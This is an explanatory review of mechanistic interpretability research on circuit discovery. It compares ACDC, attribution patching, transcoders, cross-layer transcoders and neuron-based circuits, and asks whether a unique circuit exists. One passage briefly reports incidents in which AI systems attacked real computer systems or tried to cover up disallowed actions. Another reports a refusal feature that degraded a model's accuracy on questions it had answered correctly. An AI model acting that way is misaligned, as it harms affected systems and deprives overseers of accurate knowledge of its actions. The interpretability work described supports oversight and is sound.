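# Deciding between interpretability methods that disagree about a model's circuits

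## What are circuits, and why do methods find different ones?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside a neural network to explain what the network does. Much of it is a search for circuits. A circuit is a small part of a network that, according to the researchers who propose it, produces one particular behaviour, such as finishing a sentence with the right name. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the research programme to 2020 work by Chris Olah and colleagues, which described networks as meaningful features joined by algorithms that people can follow.

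Researchers found the early circuits largely by hand. Software now does much of the searching, and *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents a library of thirteen search algorithms. Different methods often return different circuits for the same behaviour in the same network, and it is not obvious which one to believe. Statisticians met a similar problem earlier in causal discovery, the inference of cause-and-effect graphs from data, where different algorithms also produce different graphs.

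### Inside a transformer

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, that is, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. Each layer has an attention part, made of several attention heads, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Neither part overwrites the vector. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the two steps as sums:

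- vector after attention = vector before + outputs of all the heads in the layer
- vector after the MLP = vector after attention + output of the MLP

At any depth in the model, a token's vector equals its starting value plus everything that earlier parts have added. Researchers call this running total the residual stream and describe heads and MLPs as reading from it and writing to it.

An attention head moves information from one token's position to another's. It computes weights over the current and earlier tokens, called its attention pattern, and writes a transformed copy of the information at the heavily weighted ones to the current position. An MLP works on one position at a time. Each neuron in its hidden layer computes a single number from the residual stream and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, back into the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector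 into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. A higher logit means a higher probability.

### A worked case: the IOI task

The standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. The task, called indirect object identification (IOI), is to continue sentences like "Mary and John went out; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Over 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3% of the time. The average difference was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the correct name.

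A circuit is a subgraph of a model's computational graph, in which the nodes are the model's parts and the edges are the flows of information between them. Every part writes into a shared stream that all later parts read, so the number of edges grows quickly with the number of parts. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) searched for circuits in a graph of GPT-2 small with about 32,000 edges.

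To test whether a node matters, researchers ablate it by replacing its activation (the value it computes), then check how the output changes. The replacement can be zero, but Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on a node's average value as a constant. They instead used the node's average over sentences with the same grammar and three unrelated names, so that no name was the right answer. A related technique, activation patching, copies the node's value from a run on a different input. If the lead of "Mary" over "John" collapses when one head receives its value from a three-name sentence, that head was carrying something the task needs. Wang and colleagues also patched only chosen routes through the network, which let them separate a head's direct effect on the output from its effect through other heads.

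Working backwards from the logits, they found three "name mover" heads in the late layers that attend to "Mary" and copy it. To check the copying, they fed names directly through the heads' output matrices. The name was among the five top-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Earlier "S-inhibition" heads make the name movers attend less to the repeated name. Even earlier "duplicate token" heads detect that a name has occurred twice. The whole circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

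Researchers usually test a proposed circuit for faithfulness by ablating everything outside it and measuring how closely the remainder reproduces the full model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues also required the circuit to contain every node the model uses for the task (completeness) and no irrelevant ones (minimality). The circuit they proposed failed the most demanding of these tests.

Wang and colleagues intervened only on attention heads and left the MLPs running, so their circuit of 26 heads includes no MLPs. When they knocked out all the MLPs after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task at all. A method that counted MLPs as nodes would therefore have to return a different circuit.

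### How the methods search

ACDC, an algorithm by Conmy and colleagues, automates the patching. The user chooses the units, normally heads and MLPs, and supplies ordinary prompts along with corrupted ones that shouldn't trigger the behaviour. The algorithm starts at the output and works back through the graph. At each edge, it substitutes the corrupted value and measures how far the model's predictions move from the full network's, using the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If the substitution adds less than a fixed threshold to the divergence, the algorithm removes the edge permanently. The remaining edges form the circuit. On the Greater-Than task, where the model must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. ACDC has to run the model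 once for every edge it tries.

Attribution patching replaces those thousands of runs with an estimate from calculus. Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores the edge from node u to node v, in the form that Seth and colleagues give, as

(clean activation of u − corrupted activation of u) · (gradient of the task metric at v)

The gradient measures how fast the metric changes as the input to v changes, so the product approximates the loss in performance from patching that edge. One forward and backward pass scores every edge, and the highest-scoring edges make up the circuit. The approximation assumes that the metric changes linearly with the input to v, which is often false. EAP-IG refines the method with integrated gradients, averaging the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean input. This takes a few more passes.

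Another family of methods learns the circuit by training. The network's weights stay fixed while an optimiser adjusts a mask, a number between 0 and 1 for each unit, to preserve the behaviour while switching off as much of the network as possible. In the version of Subnetwork Probing that Conmy and colleagues adapted, the mask blends each unit's clean activation with its corrupted one, and rounding the mask to 0 or 1 at the end gives a definite subgraph. Edge Pruning masks edges instead, and DiscoGP masks both edges and individual weights. Because the optimiser adjusts all the mask entries together, it can account for combinations that an edge-by-edge search never tries, but it is also freer to find a subgraph that happens to score well.

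All of these methods can run on heads and MLPs, which are large parts that do many unrelated jobs. Single neurons are finer, but many appear to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation has been superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to undo this. An SAE is a second network that learns a long list of directions and rebuilds each activation vector of the original as a sum of only a few of them. These directions, called features, become the nodes. Edges are harder to get, because each feature mixes many neurons and the route from one feature to a later one passes through all of them. Researchers resort to patching or gradients, which describe only the prompt being tested. In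 an example from Dunefsky and colleagues, a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature in one sentence, but patching in that sentence cannot show whether an English surname would have done the same.

Transcoders avoid this difficulty by imitating the MLP itself. A per-layer transcoder (PLT) predicts the MLP's output from its input, using a much wider hidden layer in which few features are active at once. The weight of an edge from one feature to a later one at the same token is then the earlier feature's activation multiplied by the overlap between the direction that feature writes and the direction the later one reads. The activation depends on the prompt, but the overlap is fixed once training ends, so it describes a connection that holds across inputs.

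In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and may contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model with CLTs. With their largest CLT, the substitute model's top next token matched the original's on half of the test prompts, which were chosen so that the original was right but not very confident. To study a single prompt, they add back the CLT's errors on that prompt and freeze the attention patterns at the original model's values. The substitute then matches the original perfectly on that prompt, and every influence between features is linear. An attribution graph shows these influences as edges, and the edges into a feature sum to its input. Pruning cuts the number of nodes about tenfold while losing a fifth of the behaviour explained,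 but hundreds of nodes can still remain.

The substitute can match the model perfectly on one prompt without taking the same steps. Ameisen and colleagues call taking the same steps mechanistic faithfulness, and they test it by perturbing a feature in the original model and comparing the results with the graph's predictions. They found general agreement, with some deviations. An attribution graph can also miss part of a circuit because it freezes attention. In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads act by changing where the name movers attend, which the graph treats as fixed. The graph could show "Mary" reaching the output but have no edge explaining why "John" did not.

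Some researchers have recently returned to building circuits from neurons. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, traces which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output. When the researchers ablated the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass through the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. That leaves a fairly short list of neurons, which can be traced directly in the model without a second network.

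As Shi and colleagues describe it, parameter decomposition splits a network's trained weights into components, whereas SAEs split its activations. The aim is for the components to add up to the original weights, and for the network to need only a few of them on any one prompt. Those few make up the circuit for that prompt.

### Disagreement over units, edges and functions

Two circuits for the same behaviour can differ because they divide the network into different units. Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations *a* and *b*, and the output is 2*a*. If the units are neurons, the circuit has one edge, from the first neuron to the output. Another researcher might describe the same layer by the sum *p* = *a* + *b* and the difference *q* = *a* − *b*. The output is then *p* + *q*, so the circuit needs two edges. Both descriptions are correct and give the same output on every input unless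 a unit is ablated. Setting *q* to zero makes the output *a* + *b*, which depends on the second neuron even though that neuron has no effect on the output of the intact network.

Real decompositions are messier, since SAEs and transcoders only approximate the original, and researchers disagree about which decomposition to use. Ameisen and colleagues consider polysemantic neurons a major obstacle, though they say their procedure also works with neurons as nodes. Earlier work mostly looked at what makes neurons fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons write, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata goes further and proposes, as a working hypothesis, that the tangle that drove the field to learned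 features came mostly from flawed architectures and weak tools.

Sensible-looking features are only weak evidence for a decomposition. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests.

Researchers who share the same units can still disagree about which edges belong. Take two heads that each send the value 1 to the output on a clean prompt and 0 on a corrupted one. The output adds the two values but cannot exceed 1, so either head alone is enough. Here is what three of the methods make of it:

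- EAP takes the gradient at the clean input, where the total is 2 and the output has stopped responding. The gradient is zero, so both edges score zero and the circuit contains neither head.
- ACDC patches the first edge it visits, sees no change and deletes it. Patching the other edge now destroys the output, so that one stays, and which head survives depends on the order of the search.
- EAP-IG averages the gradient as the total rises from 0 to 2. The output responds over half of that range, each edge scores 0.5, and both heads stay.

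EAP has failed in this case. The other two methods differ partly because they define a circuit differently. A single head is enough to produce the behaviour, although both heads take part in producing it.

Trained networks contain this kind of redundancy. Wang and colleagues found "backup" name movers that take over the copying only after someone ablates the regular ones, so testing brings out a different circuit. Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC's result depended on the search order in one of their cases, and that all the methods they compared were very sensitive to the choice of corrupted prompts. Identifiability is the separate question of whether more evidence would always narrow the candidates to one. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) consider identifiability critical to understanding why the field is prone to false discoveries, and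 point out that several kinds of method give plausible explanations even of networks with random, untrained weights.

Researchers can agree on every node and edge of a circuit and still disagree about what it computes. Suppose two researchers accept the same few heads for the IOI task, but one thinks the heads output the name that occurs only once, and the other thinks they output whichever name differs from the most recent one. In every IOI sentence the most recent name is the repeated one, so the two rules give identical answers across the whole dataset, and no faithfulness score computed on it can favour either. A new sentence such as "After John met John's brother, Mary gave a drink to" can distinguish them, because the first rule predicts "Mary" and the second predicts "John". Such disputes are probably the easiest to settle in principle, provided that someone thinks of a sentence on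 which the rules give different answers.

### Why the answer matters

Disagreement between methods matters most clearly when developers need to know why a model did something they did not want. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) took 129 two-choice questions that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answered correctly and added a statement that the user meant to do harm with the answer. Accuracy fell to 48.1%. The model might have come to represent the wrong option as true, or it might have recognized the right one and failed to use it, and these faults would need different repairs. The researchers traced the drop to a refusal feature that lowered attention to the correct option, and suppressing it brought accuracy back to 93%. A method that found a different circuit would have led them to repair something else. This kind of investigation is now replacing the search for complete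 explanations. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) wrote that Anthropic's team, which had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks in full, had turned to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team made this change partly because of the growing need to investigate incidents in which AI systems had attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up disallowed actions. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The change makes it easier for a circuit to be useful, because an investigator who wants to know what caused one action can accept two rival circuits as long as both identify the same cause.

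## How far do neurons, transcoders and cross-layer transcoders disagree?

Neurons, per-layer transcoders (PLTs) and cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) all divide the same MLPs into units, but their circuits can differ in how many steps the model appears to take. Ameisen and colleagues counted short paths among the main advantages of CLTs. The average path from prompt to output was 2.3 steps in a CLT graph and 3.7 in a PLT graph. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the PLT graph contained a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features, all of which the CLT collapsed into features at layer 1.

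Some of this shortening is probably harmless. When several layers in a row each add a little to the same direction in the residual stream, they act like one large MLP, and a single feature can reasonably stand for all of them. Researchers call this cross-layer superposition. But in the PLT graph, the Copenhagen features also activated a Denmark feature, and these features then reinforced one another in a chain that the CLT graph did not show. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledged that if the original model also contains this chain, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful.

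### A network with a known circuit

To find out whether CLTs can go wrong in this way, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, wrote the weights of a small network by hand. It has two MLP layers and no attention, and it computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is +1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. Layer 0 has four neurons:

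- e = ReLU(a − b − 1)
- f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
- g = ReLU(c − d − 1)
- h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1. If a is −1 and b is 1, then f is 1. If a and b are equal, both neurons are 0. So e + f equals 1 exactly when a XOR b is true, and g + h does the same for c and d. Layer 1 has a single neuron, i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 when both XORs are true and 0 otherwise. Each of the nine values has its own part of the residual stream, so the circuit is unambiguous. The inputs determine e, f, g and h, and these determine i.

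Lange and colleagues then trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly using only eight layer-0 features, and none of its layer-1 features was ever active. Four of the eight each respond to a different one of the four input combinations that make the whole expression true, and write the correct values for both layers. The other four detect that one of the XORs is false and cancel the corresponding values. The CLT had replaced a two-step calculation with a lookup table. A PLT also reconstructed everything perfectly, but its layer-1 features read only from e, f, g and h, as the real neuron does.

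The two descriptions lead to different predictions about interventions inside the network. Suppose a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, so that e, g and i are all 1. Setting e to zero changes i to ReLU(1 − 1), which is 0. In the CLT's circuit, i comes straight from the inputs, which haven't changed, so i should stay at 1. Lange and colleagues recommend a general version of this test, cutting the connection between two layers. If the layers are only reinforcing the same feature, the behaviour should persist, but in their network it did not.

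PLTs are not immune to such failures, as a toy network for absolute values on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread had already shown.

### Why skipping a step is cheap

A CLT's training minimises its reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty. In the version by Ameisen and colleagues, a feature with activation *a* adds

λ · tanh(c · ‖W‖ · *a*)

to the penalty, where λ and c are constants. W is the list of the feature's decoder vectors (the vectors it writes to each layer) joined end to end, and ‖W‖ is the length of the result. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to one layer has ‖W‖ = 1. If it writes another vector of length 1 to a second layer, ‖W‖ rises only to √2, or about 1.41, because lengths at right angles combine by Pythagoras' theorem. Writing to N layers gives √N, whereas N separate features would cost N times as much as one. The tanh function also levels off, so a strongly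 active feature pays even less for its extra decoders. Some CLTs use a TopK rule instead, which keeps a fixed number of the most active features and ignores the size of their decoders. Extra decoders then cost nothing.

A shallow network usually needs far more units than a deep one to do the same job, but the sparsity penalty on the shortcut depends only on the features that are active on a given input. A lookup table with thousands of entries is still sparse if only one or two fire at a time. The table needs an entry for every combination, so it is limited by the size of the dictionary (the full set of features). The toy network has only 16 inputs. Lange and colleagues concede that in real models the combinations may be too numerous for lookup tables, which would force a CLT to represent the intermediate steps.

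### GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B

Nobody knows the true circuits of a real language model, so Lange and colleagues tested two indirect predictions. One was that if CLTs shift computation into early layers, more of their features should be active there. They trained a CLT and a set of PLTs on GPT-2 small, using 10,000 features per layer and 100 million tokens of text. Layer 0 of the CLT often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the PLTs had similar numbers across layers.

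They also measured how much each layer's features contributed to the top prediction of Google's Gemma-2-2B, using existing transcoders and several dozen prompts. With per-layer transcoders, the total contribution built up steadily from the first layer to the last. With the cross-layer transcoder, nearly all of it came from features in layers 0 and 1.

Both results fit the theory, but they would also fit a CLT that was working properly. If a concept persists through ten layers and the CLT correctly merges it into one feature, that feature will be in the first of those layers, and activity will shift towards the start of the model. The imbalance may also depend on how people train CLTs. In a joint replication by Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and others describe CLT training in which the number of features in use generally rose from layer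 to layer, before dropping sharply in the last few.

Lange and colleagues' preferred remedy is to penalise each layer's decoder separately, so that N decoders incur the same penalty as N features. They had not tried it, but someone who had done so while training CLTs for Qwen 3 replied online that it made little difference to the spread of active features across layers. This single informal report is weak evidence against the idea that the joined decoder norm is the main cause of the imbalance.

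### Two accounts of the MIT licence

The disagreement has practical consequences in a case from Gemma-2-2B. The MIT licence, which comes with a lot of software, contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Given the text up to "or", the model predicts "sell" with nearly 100% probability. It could be reciting memorised text or relying on general knowledge of English.

In the PLT graph, two groups of late features combine to produce the answer. One promotes words such as "sell", "sold" and "sale". The other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more verbs in the same form, and it receives direct connections from the verbs earlier in the list. A few connections from licence-specific words may carry memorised information. On this account, the model always applies its general grammar, and memorisation adds a small correction.

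The CLT graph also has a feature for saying "sell" and one that fires at the commas in this particular list. Both connect mainly to features in layers 0 and 1 that identify individual tokens or are active almost everywhere. Lange and colleagues found no counterpart to the verb-list features, and the graph suggests that the model is just looking up a memorised text.

To check that the verb-list features were real, the researchers generated 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs. The features fired where expected in 11 of them and did not fire in any of 20 control prompts. Steering the features in the negative direction made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell". In a licence the researchers had invented, the same steering pushed the model from "publish" towards "publishing".

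The invented licence is the better evidence, because the model had no memorised text to look up. With the real licence, a memorised lookup could write to the same direction as the grammar features, so steering would change the verb either way. Lange and colleagues accept that the CLT could be right here and that the intermediate step could be an artefact of the PLTs. The two sets of transcoders also came from different developers, so differences in size or training may explain part of the mismatch. One reader suggested that the CLT had just missed a feature in this case. The researchers replied that the training objective makes such omissions systematic, and that they were working on more examples.

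### Does faithfulness mean more than correct prediction?

Another reader proposed testing the toy network on inputs other than +1 and −1. Suppose a = 3, b = −1 and c = d = 1. The real network gives e = 3 and i = 2, a positive answer even though c XOR d is false. Nothing in the 16 training cases would lead a lookup table to make the same mistake. This reader considered a circuit faithful if it correctly predicts what the model will do on such unusual inputs.

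The researchers liked the test but thought faithfulness required more. Two models might both multiply any pair of numbers perfectly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. No input would distinguish them, even though their circuits would differ. The reader replied that they cared about unfaithfulness only insofar as it led to wrong predictions about unusual inputs.

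This dispute is smaller than it looks if predictions about interventions also count. The two multiplying models would respond differently to damage, just as setting e to zero has different effects in the toy network and its CLT. The reader's standard is probably enough for forecasting a model's answers, but anyone who wants to disable one step of a computation, or to check that a model calculates an answer rather than recalling it, needs a circuit that includes the step.

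### The case for neurons

A circuit made of the model's own neurons avoids the risk that a substitute, such as a transcoder, will take different steps from the model. Ameisen and colleagues found that both kinds of transcoder substantially outperformed neurons. However, they chose neurons by activation, setting every neuron below a threshold to zero, and a very active neuron can still be irrelevant to the task. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that Ameisen and colleagues did not try choosing neurons by their estimated effect on the output.

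Arora and colleagues estimated these effects with RelP. This method replaces each nonlinear operation with a linear one that gives the same value on the current input, then scores all the neurons in a single backward pass. They tested it on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where the model should continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". A circuit of about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb, and ablating those neurons removed nearly all of it. Circuits of SAE features that performed as well were no smaller. Earlier comparisons had often used the MLP's output coordinates instead of its neurons, which alone made circuits about 100 times larger.

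This is good evidence that neurons belong in such comparisons, but it doesn't show that they beat transcoders, because here they were compared with SAEs. A circuit with few neurons can also still be complex. When Arora and colleagues also pruned the connections between neurons, they needed about 100,000 edges to pass 80% faithfulness.

The companion paper to Ameisen and colleagues' work includes a well-known case in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In its CLT graph, the model appeared to go from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues also traced this question in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found 257 important neurons. They picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into the same six groups as the CLT features, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the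 capitals of other states. In most of 50 similar questions, changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state.

The matching labels are weaker evidence than the interventions, since the researchers chose 23 neurons out of 257 and knew which groups to expect. But the CLT graph included Texas, so CLTs do not always skip the middle step. The shortcut may not have appeared because a table that sent every city directly to its state capital would need many entries.

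### Neurons inside transcoders

Neuron and transcoder graphs may sometimes agree because they contain nearly the same units. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 publicly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found many "neuron features", which each closely copy a single neuron.

In these models, a neuron's activation is σ(g) · u, where g and u measure how far the input points along two weight vectors, W_gate and W_up, and σ is a smooth function similar to ReLU. The neuron responds mainly to the direction W_up + W_gate when its activation is large and positive, and to W_up − W_gate when it is large and negative. The researchers therefore treat each neuron as two units with opposite outputs. They count a transcoder feature as a neuron feature if the directions it reads and writes both have a cosine similarity above 0.6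 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. A cosine similarity of 1 means the directions are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

Two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 27B, neuron features made up 37.1% of the transcoder's dictionary and 82.8% of its activations. In Gemma 3 1B, the smallest Gemma 3 model tested, they still accounted for 57.9% of activations. These figures use the looser threshold at a favourable depth. With the stricter threshold, averaged over the second half of each model, the share of activations ranged from 14% to 59%. Neuron features were scarcer in the early layers of attribution graphs, where they made up at most a third of the nodes. They also fired only about a third as often as the neurons they resembled, so even a close copy covers only some of its neuron's activations.

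The researchers then checked which features reappeared when they retrained a transcoder from a different random starting point. In a TopK dictionary of about a million features, only 22,000 did, and nearly half of those were neuron features. The layer has 20,480 units when each neuron is counted twice, so the dictionary had only slightly more stable features than the layer had neuron directions. The result depends on the type of transcoder. A JumpReLU transcoder, which gives each feature its own activation threshold, had 67,000 stable features out of 262,000, and only 13,000 of its features were neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain the rest of the stable features.

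They also compared transcoders with the MLP's Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each output would change if each input changed slightly. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a transcoder's Jacobian had a similarity of about 0.3 to the MLP's. The neuron features alone did as well, and all the other features together reached only about 0.05. This comparison somewhat favours neurons, because the MLP's Jacobian is itself a sum of contributions from neurons. It also covers only small changes, but a circuit has to predict the effects of large ones too.

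Transcoders still did better on several of the researchers' measures:

| Measure | Better units |
|---|---|
| Reconstructing the MLP's output | Transcoder features |
| Matching the full model's predictions | Neurons, after training a linear correction |
| Detecting general concepts (113 tasks) with one unit | Neurons, or a near tie |
| Having a unit for a specific two-word phrase | Transcoder features (75.6% of phrases against 0% in Gemma 3 4B) |
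| Staying interpretable at weaker activations | Transcoder features |
| Replacement score, the share of influence on the output that a graph traces back to the prompt | Google's Gemma Scope transcoders, but not TopK transcoders |

A large dictionary helps with phrases such as "social security", which are too rare to have their own neurons in a model of this size but can be represented by one of a transcoder's 262,000 features. The transcoder's features were also more specific than the neurons when Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red". Three neurons in one layer were active: one responds to "red" and "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to words that sound like "red", such as "Ted". A TopK transcoder had features that fired most strongly only on "red", two of which were roughly weighted sums of a few neurons. The transcoder's graph is easier to read here,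 but Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model uses such a combination as one unit.

They also looked briefly at two CLTs and found that the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron in its own layer (correlations from −0.59 to −0.93). They take this as a sign that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. But a feature that correctly merged the work of several layers would not closely match a single neuron either, so this result is ambiguous in the same way as the evidence from GPT-2 small.

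Cammarata, of Goodfire, makes a much stronger claim for neurons. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He attributes most of the apparent mixing to neurons' jobs expanding during training. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He warns that the percentages depend on how much weight one gives to weak activations. Neurons did worse than transcoder features on weak activations in Shabalin and Piotrowski's tests, so the case for neurons is best supported for their strongest activations.

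### Where the graphs agree

Cross-layer transcoders generally had better replacement scores than per-layer transcoders, even with the same number of parameters, but the difference was not dramatic. Several groups have independently rebuilt the software for attribution graphs and, according to Lindsey and colleagues, reproduced many of the original findings. This makes it unlikely that the main findings came from errors in one group's code. It is weaker evidence that the graphs are right, because all the groups trained transcoders on similar objectives and could share the same biases.

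All three methods might miss how a model adds numbers, for example. Other research suggests that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them using trigonometry, but Lindsey and colleagues found that attribution graphs instead show lookup-table features, each for certain combinations of inputs. They suspect that transcoders break up the geometry of the model's representations. They also note that a graph covers only one prompt, so it can show how a model computes 57 + 39 but not directly how it adds any two numbers.

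Shabalin and Piotrowski's results suggest that part of the difference comes from looking at only a single prompt. Earlier researchers had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer, whose activity rises and falls periodically as the numbers change. Shabalin and Piotrowski charted transcoder features over all pairs of numbers from 1 to 99 and found the same periods. Most of the relevant features were neuron features. Removing the largest set they tested, which had 87 features, cut the model's accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%, compared with 23.6% for removing the neurons.

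They dismiss the 24 of these 87 features that match the neurons least well as artefacts of training, because removing those alone had no noticeable effect. But accuracy was 75.2% with only the other 63 removed, and fell to 30.6% with all 87 removed. The 24 features therefore seem to matter once the others are gone, much like the backup heads in the IOI circuit.

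## Is there a single correct circuit to find?

Neurons and transcoders give different circuits partly because they are different units. But a network can have several rival circuits even when researchers agree on the units, the behaviour and the test that a circuit must pass. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) borrows the term "identifiability" from statistics for this problem. It calls an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed set of standards. Two explanations conflict if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but give different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

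Whether there is a single correct circuit therefore depends on the standards a circuit must meet as well as on the network. If a circuit only has to be faithful, there is never just one, because anyone can add a node that has no effect on the output. Requiring the smallest faithful circuit would rule out such nodes, but *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) drops this requirement because finding the smallest circuit is computationally intractable. Two circuits can also tie for smallest, as in the earlier example where either of two heads was enough to produce the output.

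Causal discovery has a similar problem with Markov equivalence classes, which are sets of causal graphs that researchers cannot tell apart from observation alone. The true graph is hidden in that field, whereas interpretability researchers have every weight of the network and can intervene on any part of it. They already know the full computation and are trying to decide which simplified description of it is right.

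### Counting every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute XOR that was small enough for them to check every candidate circuit. It had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. They ran every possible subgraph by itself, with all other nodes and edges removed, and 85 of them gave the correct output for every input.

They then looked for logic gates that could describe the neurons in these circuits. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are false, 1 when one is true and 2 when both are true. The neuron is an OR gate if any activation above 0.5 counts as "on", and an AND gate if the threshold is 1.5. Either label is acceptable as long as the later neurons can be labeled consistently with it. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent sets of labels each, or 45,543 in total.

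Researchers can also work in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues took two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and searched for groups of neurons that matched each gate. Patching a matched group had to change the network's output exactly as the algorithm's output would change. Both algorithms passed this test, and there were 159 ways to place them in the network.

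Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had the same problem, with 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

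XOR has only four possible inputs, so it is an easy test to pass, and many of the 85 circuits probably differ by just a few connections. A language task with thousands of prompts is a harder test. But the counts for the wider networks are underestimates, because the researchers had to skip the denser circuits. They also found that choosing the sparsest explanation still left more than one candidate. There is some evidence that confidence matters in real language models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of chosen neuron groups and found that alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

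Méloux and colleagues leave open whether this is a problem, since physicists also use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

### Two IOI circuits with few edges in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, deliberately searched for rival circuits in GPT-2 small. They used the mask-training method DiscoGP, which learns a number l_e for each edge e. A function σ turns this number into a value between 0 and 1 that reflects how likely the mask is to keep the edge. The usual loss penalises wrong answers, large circuits, and circuits that leave the rest of the network able to do the task. After finding a first circuit R, Chen and colleagues ran the search again with an extra penalty for overlap:

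L = L_fidelity + λ_s · L_sparsity + λ_c · L_complete + λ_o · L_overlap

L_overlap = (1/|E|) · Σ σ(l_e), summed over the edges e in R

|E| is the number of edges in the whole model, and each λ is a penalty weight. L_sparsity is the same sum over all edges. Keeping a new edge therefore adds a penalty of up to λ_s/|E|, while reusing an edge from the first circuit adds up to (λ_s + λ_o)/|E|, so the optimiser should reuse an edge only if it is hard to replace.

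The circuits also had to work with every other edge set to zero. This is stricter than replacing the other edges with values from a corrupted prompt, because those values can still carry useful information. Chen and colleagues call circuits that meet this standard "sheaves".

On the IOI task, Chen and colleagues found one circuit with 1,158 edges and another with 1,289. Both gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name on every prompt. They shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the 2,351 edges in either circuit. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance, although two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46 edges. The circuits overlapped much more in their heads and MLPs (64%), so they mostly connected the same parts in different ways. On eight other grammar and coding benchmarks, the edge overlap ranged from 5.1% to 11%.

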